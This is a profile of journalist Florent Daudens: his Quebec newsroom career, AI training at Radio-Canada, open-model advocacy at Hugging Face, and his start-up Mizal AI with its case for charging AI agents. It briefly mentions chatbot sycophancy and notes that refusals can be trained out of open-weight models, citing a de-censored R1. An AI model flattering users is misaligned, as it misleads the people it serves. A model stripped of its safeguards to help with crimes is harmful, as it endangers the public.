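# Florent Daudens: from Quebec newsrooms to Hugging Face and Mizal AI

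## What did Florent Daudens do in Quebec's newsrooms?

Florent Daudens is a journalist and former newsroom manager in Montreal who now makes AI products for news organisations. He co-founded Mizal AI and has been its chief executive since November 2025. Before that, he spent about 15 years in Quebec newsrooms and about a year and a half as press lead at the AI company Hugging Face. Some web pages still list him as Hugging Face's press lead.

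Daudens spent nearly all of his newsroom years at Le Devoir and Radio-Canada. Le Devoir is an independent French-language daily in Montreal, smaller than its main rivals and known more for analysis than for breaking news. Radio-Canada is the French-language arm of Canada's national public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada.

Hugging Face runs the Hugging Face hub, a website where people publish and download AI models, datasets and small apps. Many of the models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run the trained parameters (the numbers set during training), whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. Daudens usually says "open-source AI", by which he means AI that others can download, inspect, change and share, but he often uses the phrase for models that are only open-weight. He also often talks about AI agents, which are AI systems that take several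 steps towards a goal and use tools such as search or a browser.

Most of the dates and figures for Daudens's career come from his own LinkedIn profile, which Stackforce's *Florent Daudens* reproduces. ISOJ's *Florent Daudens*, a conference biography, gives the same outline of his senior posts, but speakers often supply these biographies themselves, so the agreement doesn't prove much. The evidence is better for the 2018 relaunch of Le Devoir's website and the AI training at Radio-Canada from 2023, because other people wrote about both.

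### The federation, freelancing and Radio-Canada, 2005 to 2016

Daudens moved to Montreal at 18, he told Mozilla in an interview for *At Hugging Face, a former journalist helps make AI more accessible*. He took a communications degree at the Université du Québec à Montréal, then worked from 2005 to 2008 as a project manager at the Fédération professionnelle des journalistes du Québec (FPJQ), the province's professional association of journalists. His CV doesn't describe the projects. In 2008 he worked briefly as an editor on the digital desk of the Montreal daily La Presse. He also freelanced for outlets including the French news site Rue89 and the broadcaster France Télévisions.

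Radio-Canada hired Daudens as a digital journalist in September 2008, and he worked on its news and business desks for two years. In September 2010 he became its social media editor. He reported on social platforms for the website, television and radio, and ran Radio-Canada's news accounts on those platforms. By his account, the Twitter feed became the most followed of any media outlet in Canada, with 400,000 followers "at the time", though he doesn't say when that was.

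In those three years, he says, he brought Chartbeat into the newsroom, a service that shows editors in real time how many people are reading each page. He also introduced liveblogs (running pages of short updates) and live threads on Twitter, covered several election campaigns, and directed a web documentary called "10 Muslims, 10 Years Later".

In September 2013 he became editor for new formats, working on data visualisations, video explainers, web documentaries and television stories recut for the web. On Stackforce he lists skills that fit this period, including D3.js, a library for drawing interactive charts in a browser, and QGIS, a mapping program. He has since described himself as a former data journalist. He also coached other journalists on working for the web and acted as a go-between with the analytics and digital media departments. By 2016 he had spent several years introducing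 colleagues to unfamiliar tools and teaching them how to use them, much as he did with AI seven years later.

### Le Devoir and its new website

Le Devoir hired him in May 2016 to run its digital news. The editor-in-chief, Luce Julien, had arrived three months earlier, also from Radio-Canada, where she had once headed digital coverage. The paper was then modernising all its print and digital publications.

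Daudens told Pieuvre, a Montreal news site that interviewed him about the relaunch, that the paper had already begun revising its mobile app when he arrived. He and his colleagues continued the work and released the app about a year before the new website. On his CV, he lists launching the app, with "more than 400k users since 2015". That count starts before he joined the paper, so his work can't account for all of those users.

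He said a new website was the natural second step. The interview gives the launch day only as "Monday". In its weekend edition of 27 and 28 January, Le Devoir (2018) carried a note from its publisher, Brian Myles, promising readers an improved site, adapted to smartphones, in less than two weeks. If the paper kept to that schedule, the site launched on either 29 January or 5 February 2018.

Until then Le Devoir had run two websites, the main one and a separate version for phones at m.ledevoir.com, a common arrangement in the early years of smartphones. A single article could have two addresses, with two layouts to maintain. The new site was adaptive, meaning that each article had one address and the page rearranged its text and photographs to fit a phone, tablet or computer screen. Daudens said the aim had been to have an adaptive site from the outset, and the phone version disappeared.

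He gave two practical reasons for the redesign. The first was that separate mobile sites had become much less effective, and he said search engines even penalised them, which matters to a newspaper that relies on search to bring in new readers. The second was speed. He and his colleagues had also rebuilt the underlying technology and worked on loading times, which he called the sinews of war for everyone in the business. He added that websites need redoing fairly often anyway. Both reasons are plausible, but he gave no figures for search traffic or loading times before and after, so the interview doesn't show how well the redesign worked.

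Daudens said that the paper had run test phases and that most reader comments were positive, though he conceded that a redesign always upsets habits. Some readers complained that they could no longer find their way around, and some wanted the site to follow the logic of the printed newspaper more closely. He replied that the paper was not taking that approach, because it treated digital publishing as a medium in its own right. The front page, for instance, would change with the time of the week and might carry much stronger images at the weekend.

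The complaint about a thinner home page seems to have come from the interviewer. Pieuvre observed that fewer articles appeared to reach the new home page than older versions, and asked whether the airier design meant less journalism. Daudens replied that the home page is only one part of a site and that many people never see it, because they arrive directly at an article from social media, for example. He added that the many links on the old page had not suited Le Devoir, which has never tried to publish everything and focuses on analysis.

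The first reply is reasonable. A short home page matters less now that most readers reach articles by other routes, but loyal readers who still start there have to search harder. The second is an editorial argument, and a slightly surprising one from someone who had just declined to follow the logic of print, because it kept the newspaper's habit of selecting stories even as he dropped its layout. He didn't say in either reply whether the number of articles on the whole site had fallen.

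Daudens's CV says that he launched the app and "revamped our website, tablet application and print layout". There is no reason to doubt that he played a leading part in the website, since he explained it to the press. But when CBC/Radio-Canada (2018) announced in May of that year that Julien was returning to run its French-language news and current affairs, it credited her with launching the new website and app "with the Le Devoir team". His role in the print layout is more doubtful, because Myles wrote that the paper had given the redesign of its graphic grid to Lucie Lacava, an outside designer who had also designed *D*, its weekend magazine. Chouinard (2018) interviewed Lacava about the work as her redesign in *Content first and foremost says Lucie Lacava*. Daudens may have helped to manage the print project, but Lacava designed it.

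The audience figures from the time are encouraging, but they stop before the new site opened, so they don't measure its effect. Myles reported that Le Devoir had 674,000 digital readers and 637,000 print readers in the measurements for October 2016 to September 2017, up 5% and 3.6% on the previous quarter's results. Across all its editions, it reached 1.07 million people a week, compared with 2.32 million for La Presse+, the tablet edition of La Presse, and 2.96 million for the Journal de Montréal. More than 40% of its readers were between 18 and 34, which Myles cited as proof that the readership was not aging. He noted that the period matched the rollout of the new app. It also matched a run of prize-winning advertising campaigns aimed at new subscribers, and the totals don't separate the app's effect from that of the campaigns.

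Julien took up her post at Radio-Canada at the end of July 2018, and in October Daudens began running the newsroom at Le Devoir, a job he calls "managing editor" in English. He was responsible for all daily coverage, with ten managers under him and more than 100 employees in the newsroom. He says that he put the paper's strategic plan into effect, designed a new digital strategy, and made audience figures easier for the newsroom to access and use. These are all his own statements, and his CV lists no product or result from his nearly four years in the job, the most senior he has held in a newsroom. He had also begun teaching digital journalism at the Université de Montréal in 2016.

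### AI training at Radio-Canada

In July 2022, Daudens returned to Radio-Canada as a director of newsgathering and programming for national and international news. He oversaw daily coverage and supervised the editorial teams in Montreal, the parliamentary bureaus in Quebec City and Ottawa, and the foreign bureaus. A few months later, the release of ChatGPT made generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) an urgent subject for newsrooms.

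According to his CV, Daudens developed and carried out an AI strategy for the news department and trained over 100 journalists. The strategy does not seem to be public. The training is much better documented: the Online News Association's *Case Study* of the programme says Daudens began and led it. The association is a professional body for digital journalists, so this is an outside account, though Daudens is the only person it quotes.

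The programme started in September 2023 and had three parts. One was a three-hour introduction open to anyone in the newsroom, including camera operators. It covered machine learning (software that finds patterns in examples instead of following hand-written rules), generative AI, the ethics of using such systems, and how to write prompts, the instructions users type into them. Another was an expertise group of machine-learning developers, analysts and journalists, who met every two weeks to discuss new developments, suggest stories and compare projects.

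Daudens talked most about the third part, workshops called prompt clinics. Journalists who had taken the introduction picked a task from their own work that AI might help with and tried to build something usable for it. Participants came to use AI for transcribing interviews, extracting data from documents and drafting news quizzes, and the newsroom collected its prompts in a shared library. "They have to make mistakes with AI," he said of the participants, because that is where learning starts. That is sensible in a workshop, where a bad output does no harm, but someone has to keep such mistakes off live news pages, where they would reach the public.

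One clinic produced the programme's best-known result, a way of using AI to help produce "En Bref", the short news summaries in Radio-Canada's app and on its website. The Online News Association credits it with considerable time savings. But the same passage describes the new version as a prototype that had yet to be phased into the newsroom's routine, so the savings seem to be expected rather than measured. The reported change of mood from fear to curiosity also has little evidence behind it. The case study mentions surveys showing high satisfaction after the training but gives no scores or response rates. One lesson it lists is that Radio-Canada should have rolled out the introductory sessions faster.

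The two accounts give nearly the same number of people trained. The case study's figure of over 100 covers staff from television, radio and the web, a wider group than the "journalists" in the CV. It also includes people trained up to the time of writing, when Daudens had already moved to Hugging Face, so a few may have trained after he left. He led the programme for about six months.

The biography accompanying the Mozilla interview says Daudens "helped shape ethical guidelines for AI", but doesn't name the employer or the document. J-Source, a Canadian publication about journalism, lists CBC among the large newsrooms with AI policies or guidelines. The most obvious candidate is the AI charter that CBC/Radio-Canada adopted for the whole company, though it was probably adopted after he left. The case study dates the charter to "last May" and describes Daudens as already working at Hugging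 Face, so that most likely means May 2024 or later. He could still have contributed to drafts, or to earlier rules inside the news department.

Others at Radio-Canada were also working out how to approach generative AI, and the news department's strategy was one part of that larger effort. In RedTech's *AI makes inroads at Radio Canada*, Maxime St. Pierre, the general manager of digital media, described a cautious approach to the technology and a partnership with Ivado, a research consortium, to understand it better.

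The best evidence that the training was useful is that CBC, the English side of the company, adopted it too. J-Source reports that CBC adapted Radio-Canada's programme into a full-day course and set out to train every employee, from summer hires to people with thirty years' service. Radio-Canada also created a post for an AI editorial specialist. Daudens had left the broadcaster in March 2024 and joined Hugging Face the next month. He later told Mozilla that he had wanted to help make AI open and accessible.

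## What did he do at Hugging Face, and why did he want newsrooms to use open models?

Daudens worked at Hugging Face, remotely from Montreal, from the end of April 2024 until September 2025. In a late 2024 interview with the Reuters Institute, *This journalist wants you to try open-source AI*, he said he had always been the person "with a technical edge" in editorial companies and had come to want a broader impact on the profession. He gave Mozilla another reason in June 2025. As a data journalist he had seen open source act as a "force multiplier for learning, creativity, and community", and he thought the effect was even stronger with AI. He told the Reuters Institute that nobody who made data visualisations built them all from scratch, because they could reuse other people's libraries, tutorials and code snippets.

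### The press lead's two jobs

Daudens shared the press work with a colleague, Brigitte Tousignant. They explained open-source AI to reporters and put them in touch with the company's researchers. Daudens said Hugging Face encourages its researchers to talk about their work without needing many approvals, so a reporter could question the person who built a model instead of a spokesperson. That helps on a technical story, though the researcher is still talking about an employer's product. According to his CV on Stackforce, Daudens also worked with start-ups and large technology companies on major model releases, so part of his job was publicizing new models.

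The other half of his work was helping newsrooms use AI, as he had at Radio-Canada. He gave training, built small tools and wrote a daily newsletter of AI news. Later biographies published by ISOJ and the University of Toronto describe him as leading "AI and media innovation" at Hugging Face. But his CV lists press lead as his only title there, and Twipe's *Value Creation in the Age of AI* (2026) also introduces him as the former press lead. The newer phrase fairly describes his work with newsrooms, but there is no sign that it was a separate post.

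In late 2024 he told the Reuters Institute that Hugging Face had about 250 employees and five million users. The hub held over a million public models, around 250,000 datasets and 300,000 Spaces, which are small apps that run in a browser. He said the company had made a profit in the latest quarter and was valued at $4.5 billion. Those figures are now two years old, and the user count was approximate even then, since in December 2024 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, put the number of "AI builders" on the platform at seven million. AInauten's *Open source AI matters more than ever*, a brief news summary from 2026, reported that roughly half of the Fortune 500 use Hugging Face, though few of those companies publish news.

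By June 2024 Daudens had set up Journalists on Hugging Face, a group with a shared collection of tools and a Slack workspace where members discuss projects. The tools cover transcription, web scraping, images and sorting reader comments by sentiment. He later added tools for reading handwriting and querying datasets in plain language. He says the group grew to more than 500 members worldwide and that hundreds of journalists used the tools he developed. Joining takes little more than a click, so the membership figure is weak evidence of regular use.

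### Tools for reporters

Daudens recommended that newsrooms start with Whisper Web, which transcribes interviews. His colleague Joshua Lochner made it by adapting Whisper Turbo, an open-weight speech model from OpenAI, to run inside a web browser. When a reporter opens the page, the browser downloads the model's weights. The reporter can then turn off the internet connection and transcribe a recording, because the model runs on the reporter's own computer. The tool is free, and the recording never leaves the machine. For a reporter with a confidential source, this privacy is Daudens's best argument for open models, because a service that runs the model on its own servers has to receive the recording.

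Accuracy is a problem outside the big languages. OpenAI trained the 2022 version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, only 2,000 of them in Swedish. The resulting errors were particularly common in the smaller version, which is easier to run on a laptop. The Reuters Institute's *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2025* describes how Mikaela Åstrand of the broadcaster SVT and Leonora Vesterbacka of the National Library of Sweden trained the model on another 50,000 hours of Swedish, which cut the large version's word error rate by 47%.

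Daudens wrote the Google Sheets plugin himself, because many journalists keep their material in spreadsheets. The plugin sends text from a cell to a model on the hub. Journalists on Hugging Face's *Hugging Face in your spreadsheet?* sets out the steps. The user opens the Apps Script editor from the Extensions menu, replaces the code with Daudens's script and saves it. A tab called "Hugging Sheets" then appears in the spreadsheet, and the user adds an API key, a personal code from the settings of a Hugging Face account. If cell A2 holds a reader's comment, B1 the name of a model and C1 the question "Is this comment abusive?", the formula =HF(A2, B1, C1) returns the model's answer. The user can do the same for every comment in the column. Daudens suggested using the plugin to classify content for moderation, or to pull the names of people and companies out of text for an investigation.

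Daudens (2024) promoted the plugin with the words "No coding required!" Users paste code rather than write it, but anyone who has never opened a script editor may want help the first time. The plugin also lacks the privacy of Whisper Web, since the text sits in a Google document and then goes to an outside server. A reporter shouldn't use it on leaked files. The script's history in fdaudens and louisbrulenaudet's *huggingface-on-sheets* (2024) covers only 11 June to 3 July 2024. A year later, Hugging Face (2025) released AI Sheets, a spreadsheet-like tool that needs no pasted script and can use local models, so newsrooms now have less reason to use the plugin.

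He also encouraged newsrooms to fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on their own examples. In his example, a newsroom wants headlines that do better in search engines. It collects its best headlines, picks a model and loads the data into AutoTrain, a Hugging Face tool that handles the technical part of the training. The newsroom then owns a model that suggests headlines for new articles.

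"It's not hard to fine-tune models," he said. Training with AutoTrain may well be easy, but someone still has to prepare the examples, probably by pairing each headline with its article, and editors would have to decide what "best" means. If they go by clicks alone, the model may write clickbait. They should also compare the result with a general model given the same headlines in its prompt, which takes minutes to set up and might do just as well.

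### The news agent

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. That month Daudens published *How To Build a News Agent with GPT-OSS* (2025), a guide with all the code for an agent that searches the news and answers questions about it.

The user types a question into a chat window, such as a request for the latest climate news on the BBC. The program sends it to the model with a set of instructions and a description of four tools, one each to fetch the top headlines from Google News, search the news for a topic, search a single website, and download an article's text. The model responds with the name of a tool and, where needed, a search query. The program runs the tool and adds the results to the conversation, and the model then either calls another tool or writes its answer. If the model is still calling tools in the third round,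 the program adds a message that the model has enough information and should answer with sources. The program stops after six rounds.

A reporter gets a quick briefing with links and also learns how an agent works. Daudens told Mozilla that building an agent is the only way to understand what agents can and can't do. This one's limits are easy to find in the code. For general news questions, the model is instructed to summarise headlines and snippets without opening the articles. The topic search is set to English-language results for the United States from the past day, so a reporter in Montreal would have to edit it. The program includes a message to the model saying it has enough information, but doesn't check whether that is true or compare the finished answer with the articles cited. Daudens called the agent a proof of concept, which seems right. A reporter would need to read the linked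 articles before using anything in the briefing.

On Bluesky, Daudens (2025) advertised the guide as "no GPU, no setup". That fits the finished app, *Chat with the News*, which anyone could open in a browser. But building a copy takes Python and keys for Hugging Face, the search service Serper, and Langfuse, which logs the questions and answers. The models run on the servers of another company, Fireworks. A reporter's question therefore passes through several companies, even though anyone can download the model.

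Running everything privately is harder. The larger model needs a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, which recommends the smaller one for local use. Daudens wrote that the smaller model performed impressively in his first tests. On the retail part of Tau-Bench, a test of how well agents use tools, the smaller model scored about 55% and the larger one 68%.

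Daudens was interested in agents partly because he thought they might change how people get news. When he built an earlier prototype in February 2025, he asked whether the article would remain the best format and how news organisations would make money. At the Nordic AI in Media Summit in Copenhagen that year, he shared a panel with the AI expert David Caswell and Irene Jay Liu of the International Fund for Public Interest Media. He predicted that agents could become the next user interface and bring the death of the internet as we know it. People would send agents to websites instead of browsing themselves, and publishers might have to package news for the agents.

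He returned to the subject in July 2025 on two podcasts. With Pete Pachal on The Media Copilot (2025), he discussed an "Internet of Agents", journalists' lingering scepticism about AI, and the "product-minded reporter", who works on the product as well as the story. With Nikita Roy on Newsroom Robots, he argued that journalism's survival would depend on owning the experience as well as the content. That goal is hard to reconcile with an Internet of Agents, because a publisher whose readers send agents to fetch the news no longer owns most of the experience. He took up the problem again after co-founding Mizal AI.

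### The case for open models

Daudens described Hugging Face's core mission as fighting the concentration of power in AI. He said healthy competition is important because the technology takes so much capital and computing power. His best evidence was R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A week later, he counted more than 550 new models that other people had made from DeepSeek's eight originals. The new models had 2.5 million downloads, nearly five times as many as the originals.

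Open weights let many people build on one company's work. They do less to reduce concentration among the companies that train models, because large companies trained many of the models Daudens recommended to newsrooms. OpenAI made Whisper and gpt-oss, Meta made Llama, and Alibaba made Qwen. If such companies stop publishing weights, newsrooms can keep the models they have but won't get better ones from those companies. Daudens noted in July 2025 that Meta's open-source future was "on the line".

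He told Mozilla that open source is "the best way to stay independent from tech companies". A supplier can raise the price of a closed model or withdraw it, but a newsroom can keep running an open one it has downloaded. CJR's *Editorial Independence Means Technological Independence* (2025) reported that some European newsrooms were turning to open-source or home-grown tools as trust between the press and the big platforms eroded.

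His strongest example is Good Tape, a transcription service owned by the Danish news company Zetland. As Daudens told the story in June 2025, the engineer Jakob Steinn came across Whisper and expected his colleagues to use it for translation, but they wanted transcripts in Danish. The service grew to 2.5 million users, about a third of them journalists, and brought in $3 million a year. But Zetland had an engineer, rebuilt the transcription engine and moved it to TPUs, chips designed by Google. The company gained a lot of control over the product but still relied on big technology companies for the original model and the hardware.

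Most small newsrooms have no one like Steinn. Daudens's answer was that they could describe what they want in plain language and have AI write the first version of the code. He tried this in the summer of 2024, making a timer app in half an hour in Swift, a programming language he had never used. AI has become much better at coding since, which makes his answer stronger. But a newsroom still has to keep its tools secure and notice when the results are wrong, and making a timer app doesn't test whether it can.

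He also argued that newsrooms use large models for too many things, comparing this to using "a sledgehammer to crack a nut". A small model built for one task costs less to run and uses less energy. In February 2025 he praised the AI Energy Score, a public rating of models' energy use, and pointed out a sevenfold difference in energy use between the smallest version of Whisper and a large one. The saving is worthwhile if the small model is accurate enough, but the Swedish case shows that it may not be.

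A newsroom may not need the best model available for narrow tasks such as transcription or sorting comments. Model quality matters more for harder work, such as analysing a large set of documents, and at the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones. A newsroom could sensibly use closed models for demanding work on public material and open ones for anything confidential.

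Training data is a bigger difficulty, because Daudens told the Reuters Institute that newsrooms should understand how a model was built, on what data, and what biases could result. Newsrooms can't learn this from open weights alone. Hugging Face's *Democratization of AI, Open Source, and AI Auditing* describes the definition of open-source AI that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, was then drafting. Under that draft, developers had to share the code, the weights, and either the training data or enough detail about it for a skilled person to recreate the training. OpenAI has not published the training data for Whisper or gpt-oss, so newsrooms can't examine the models behind Whisper Web and the news agent in the way Daudens recommended. Some developers disclose more, including Hugging Face, which released its small model SmolLM3 with what Daudens called the full engineering blueprint.

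Hugging Face was also paying Daudens to make this case. The company gives most of its services away and earns money from expert support, hardware and a private version of the hub for large teams, so a newsroom that uses the free hub is a possible customer. Daudens was open about this when the Reuters Institute asked. Anyone can test Whisper Web with the internet switched off, so his paid interest matters little to the argument about confidentiality. It matters more for independence, because a newsroom that followed all his advice would depend on Hugging Face for its models, training tool and connection to outside servers.

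### Copyrighted data on the hub

The Reuters Institute asked Daudens how Hugging Face makes sure the datasets it hosts contain no copyrighted material. He pointed to the company's content policy and said its moderators look at "the origin, handling and usage of the artefact in question". Users can flag content, and the company encourages developers to fill in model cards, which give details such as a model's licence, its known biases and how it was trained.

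He didn't say that anyone checks a dataset before it goes online. The system seems to depend on uploaders being candid and on other people noticing when they aren't. A freelance reporter is unlikely to find her own articles in a dataset of billions of words. His answer also didn't cover models whose developers trained them on copyrighted work and never published the data. Many journalists object to the way technology companies have profited from scraped data, according to *Ownership, Not Just Happy Talk* (2025), a study of a language model designed with journalists.

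Daudens knew of the objection. In July 2024 he summarised an audit of 14,000 web domains, which found that websites were rapidly restricting AI developers' access. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used training dataset. In June 2025 he wrote about a US ruling in a case against Anthropic, which he called the first major AI copyright ruling. The court allowed Anthropic to train on content it had bought but not to use pirated copies. He predicted that the precedent would shape dozens of pending cases, and he and Tousignant built an online tracker to follow them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, though, and because it concerned a company that trains models, it doesn't settle what a website that hosts datasets owes the people whose work is in them.

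### His remarks on AI's risks

Daudens mostly discussed risks that a newsroom manager would meet at work. He agreed that news organisations should tell audiences when they use AI, but said that knowing how to do so was more complicated. He also asked how newsrooms could keep a "human in the loop" given the scale at which AI works, and left the question open. It is hard to answer because an editor can check twenty AI summaries a day but not two thousand. He said AI should increase workers' creativity and autonomy and not leave them feeling "deprived of their expertise". He thought editorial judgment and curiosity set journalists apart from machines.

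He relied on colleagues for much of what he said about wider risks. In January 2025 Daudens recommended a blog post by four Hugging Face colleagues on what to know before deploying agents, and wrote that "the same features that make agents powerful can make them risky". The colleagues sorted agents into five levels of autonomy and recommended measures including rigorous evaluation and more transparency. That June he shared a remark by one of the four, Giada Pistilli, about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

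In November 2024 Daudens (2024) responded to the claim that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. He cited Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, who had said that deepfakes and fake news are easier to make with closed models. Daudens argued that this was because closed models come as accessible, finished products. That is plausible for everyday misuse, but the post contains no data, and Wolf has an obvious interest in the answer. The post also leaves out the main worry about open weights, which is that nobody can recall them after release and anyone with the skill can train the safeguards out. Three months later Daudens promoted a harmless example of such retraining, a version of DeepSeek's R1 from which the search company Perplexity had removed the censorship. Someone could use similar methods to remove a model's refusal to help with a crime.

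He said little about regulation. In August 2024 he summarised SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have required AI companies to test their systems for safety before release. He gave the supporters' case and the critics' fear that it would harm open-source development, but took no side. He seems to have published no argument of his own about catastrophic risk or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), though in June 2025 he shared his colleague Margaret Mitchell's criticism of artificial general intelligence as a "super problematic concept".

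## What has he built and argued since leaving Hugging Face?

Daudens co-founded Mizal AI, a Montreal start-up, two months after leaving Hugging Face, and has run it since November 2025. He still writes and teaches, and in 2026 he argued that news publishers should start charging AI agents for information.

### Mizal AI

The Reuters Institute, in *Nordic AI in Media Summit 2026* (2026), described Mizal as a start-up offering "production agents for media companies". Daudens calls the product a "newsroom in a box". In *Six Journalists, Six Different Lines. Where Do You Draw Yours?*, a post from spring 2026, he explained that a traditional newsroom had a wire desk to scan incoming information, a rewrite desk to turn raw reports into stories, and people to check facts and tidy the prose. He had noticed reporters rebuilding these desks for themselves with chatbots and note-taking apps, held together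 with what he called duct tape. Mizal's agents are supposed to do the same jobs as one system, monitoring sources, helping with fact-checking and enforcing a house style. He insisted that it is not a chatbot that writes articles.

Daudens thinks the news industry's biggest problem is a shortage of resources. "A good prompt saves a reporter twenty minutes," he told Aspen Digital in April 2026. But a workflow in which the reporter steps in at the right moments, he said, changes what one person can cover in a week. Aspen Digital described a workflow like this at the newspaper group Mediahuis in Belgium, but did not link it to Mizal. One agent may scan feeds from parliament, another drafts the copy, and others check the facts and the legal risks. A human editor then reviews their work and decides whether to publish.

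How much time such a chain saves depends on how much checking its output needs. Ezra Eeman of the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, who has watched newsrooms adopt AI, is less optimistic than Daudens. In WAN-IFRA's *AI at work* (2026), he said that the systems still need prompting, editing and verification, and that in many cases they "introduce new steps in the workflow rather than removing them". Daudens says the results have really surprised him, but concedes that the product isn't perfect and can't do everything from day one. He hasn't published figures that would settle the matter, such as how long an editor spends correcting the agents' work.

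Daudens doesn't name his co-founder or co-founders in his CV on Stackforce, and when he describes the product, he doesn't mention customers, investors or which models it runs on. The choice of models matters because he argued for open ones at Hugging Face. Mizal has built a way to connect publishers' accounts to Claude and ChatGPT, which are closed systems, but this is for delivering journalism to readers. The newsroom agents could run on open models, closed ones or both.

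In the most recent product news, from September 2026, Daudens (2026) said in *Your journalism. Someone else's AI. Now what?* that Mizal was testing ways to keep the evidence behind a story visible when someone else's AI agent delivers the answer. He had discussed the problem at ISOJ, a journalism conference in Austin, with Zach Seward of the New York Times and Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC. Seward worried that an AI answer looks more objective than it should because it blends many sources into one confident-sounding reply. Malinarich was concerned that audiences may not know the BBC did the reporting.

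### The newsletter and the teaching

Daudens publishes a free Substack newsletter, "AI in the News", which mixes industry news with tutorials and his own arguments. In spring 2026, Reletter's directory page for the newsletter listed 25 issues and labeled it weekly, though the latest four had come out over about two months.

He still lectures at the Université de Montréal, where he says he has trained more than a hundred graduate students. The University of Toronto lists him as an instructor in AI in journalism. At the City University of New York (CUNY), he coached six experienced journalists in the first AI Journalism Lab, from May to October 2024. When the lab ended, he wrote on Hugging Face praising projects including a style checker that Ludwig Siegele built for The Economist and Monsur Hussain's system for spotting trends in WhatsApp claims that need fact-checking. He also liked the participants'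 advice to bring sceptics into testing early instead of forcing tools on them. His biographies also mention workshops at Columbia, Northwestern, Oxford and the London School of Economics.

### Why he thinks publishers should sell to agents

Early in 2026 Daudens gave a talk to product and technology managers at INMA, an association of news publishers, and wrote it up for the newsletter. In *Sell to the Agent*, he argued that for two decades publishers had earned money when people searched, clicked on a result and read the page. Now a person who asks Claude about European AI regulation gets an answer drawn from several publications and has no need to click, so the publishers earn nothing. He doesn't expect readers to make up the loss, since 83% of Americans had not paid for news in the past year and only 8% thought they had a responsibility to pay.

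The Audiencers' *Inside WAN-IFRA Marseille 2026* (2026) used a chart by Daudens showing that traffic to almost every major news site had fallen from the year before. At the same congress, A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, said rival AI models send 96% less referral traffic than a Google search. Meanwhile, AdExchanger's opinion column *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* cites the network company Cloudflare as finding that traffic from bots and agents has overtaken human traffic.

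It doesn't follow that the machines will pay. Daudens pointed to the "Claude crash" of February 2026, when shares in several information companies fell after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork. He took this to mean that information was keeping its value and only the way of collecting money for it was breaking down. But investors may have concluded that the companies' information was worth less, and Daudens himself had written a few paragraphs earlier of AI "commoditizing the value of information".

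His plan has three layers, which he says publishers must build in order.

The bottom layer is rights. A publisher states in machine-readable form what an AI system may use, for what purpose and at what price. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard for doing this, reached version 1.0 in December 2025, and Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and Quora have adopted it. It extends the idea of robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should not visit. A publisher could use RSL to allow indexing for AI search, forbid training and set a fee. "If agents don't know the rules, they can't pay," he wrote. Agents can also ignore the rules, so the publisher needs some means of enforcement.

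That is the job of the access layer. Most publishers now either block a bot or let it in. Daudens wants them to identify each agent, then admit it, charge it or limit how many requests it makes. They could also give agents a separate way in through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI systems to outside data and tools. Mizal contributes a login link that a subscriber clicks inside Claude or ChatGPT. A browser window opens, the subscriber logs in to the publisher's site, and the chatbot then has access to the account. Daudens said a Guardian subscriber could use a subscription inside ChatGPT this way "today", meaning that the technology was ready, not that the Guardian had adopted it. The link may help a publisher keep subscribers who have moved to chatbots, but the money still comes from subscriptions, which most people don't have.

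The top layer is automatic payment. The web has long had a status code, 402, that means "Payment Required", and Daudens says it sat unused for decades. (Cloudflare had in fact begun using it in 2025, in a trial that let websites charge crawlers.) The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed a protocol called x402 around the code, and the payments company Stripe integrated it in February 2026. A purchase goes like this:

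1. An agent asks a publisher's server for an article or a piece of data.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the type of token it accepts and an address for the payment.
3. The agent pays in USDC, a digital token pegged to the US dollar, and receives a transaction hash, a string of characters that identifies the payment.
4. The agent repeats its request with the hash attached as proof.
5. The server delivers the content.

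Nobody sends an invoice or opens an account. By Daudens's own description, the agent has to make two requests, one to learn the price and one to get the content, though he calls the process a single round trip. The delay hardly matters for one article, but it might for an agent that consults forty sites to answer one question.

### What the payments might add up to

Daudens calls the economics striking because a transaction can cost a fraction of a cent. He doesn't estimate what a publisher would earn, but suppose a regional newspaper charges 0.2 cents per request and agents make a million paid requests a month. The paper would take in $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. If it pays 0.05 cents in fees on each request, it would keep $18,000 a year, which isn't enough to pay a reporter.

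A large publisher would get more requests but also has higher costs. Sulzberger told the Marseille congress that the New York Times spends over $2 billion a year to publish about 500,000 original works, or roughly $4,000 each. At a fifth of a cent per request, an average work would need two million paid requests to cover its cost. Some stories might get that many, but most surely wouldn't, especially if an AI company can pay for an article once, store it and reuse it for every user who asks. The licence would have to forbid such reuse, and the publisher would have to detect violations.

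Charging more works only if the agent can't get the same information elsewhere. Daudens made this point in Copenhagen in May. He said technology companies could get their facts from a deal with a single newswire, the Reuters Institute reported. This seems to mean that small payments could be a useful supplement for a publisher with exclusive information, but bring in very little for one that mostly reports what others do.

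### Would structured knowledge sell better?

Daudens's answer is that publishers should stop thinking of the article as the thing they sell. His example is again European AI regulation. A person may want an article about it, but an agent helping a company comply would get more use from a dataset of the legal requirements, sorted by jurisdiction, linked to the source documents and kept up to date. He expects "data products" of this kind to start bringing in more revenue than articles within 12 to 24 months, so between early 2027 and early 2028.

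His main evidence comes from O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and courses for programmers. O'Reilly worked with Miso on a system that answers questions using its books and records how much each author's work contributed to each answer. Authors receive royalties based on that use. O'Reilly also launched an MCP server that lets developers ask questions inside programming tools such as Cursor and Claude Code and get cited answers based on its books, without visiting its website.

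Daudens says O'Reilly has built all three layers, but the payments he describes go from O'Reilly to its authors. They show that a publisher can solve the hard problem of tracking the use of its material closely enough to divide up the money, but not that agents pay O'Reilly. He also gives no revenue figures. The example may not apply to news, because programmers consult a good technical manual for years, while much of a news story's value is gone within a day.

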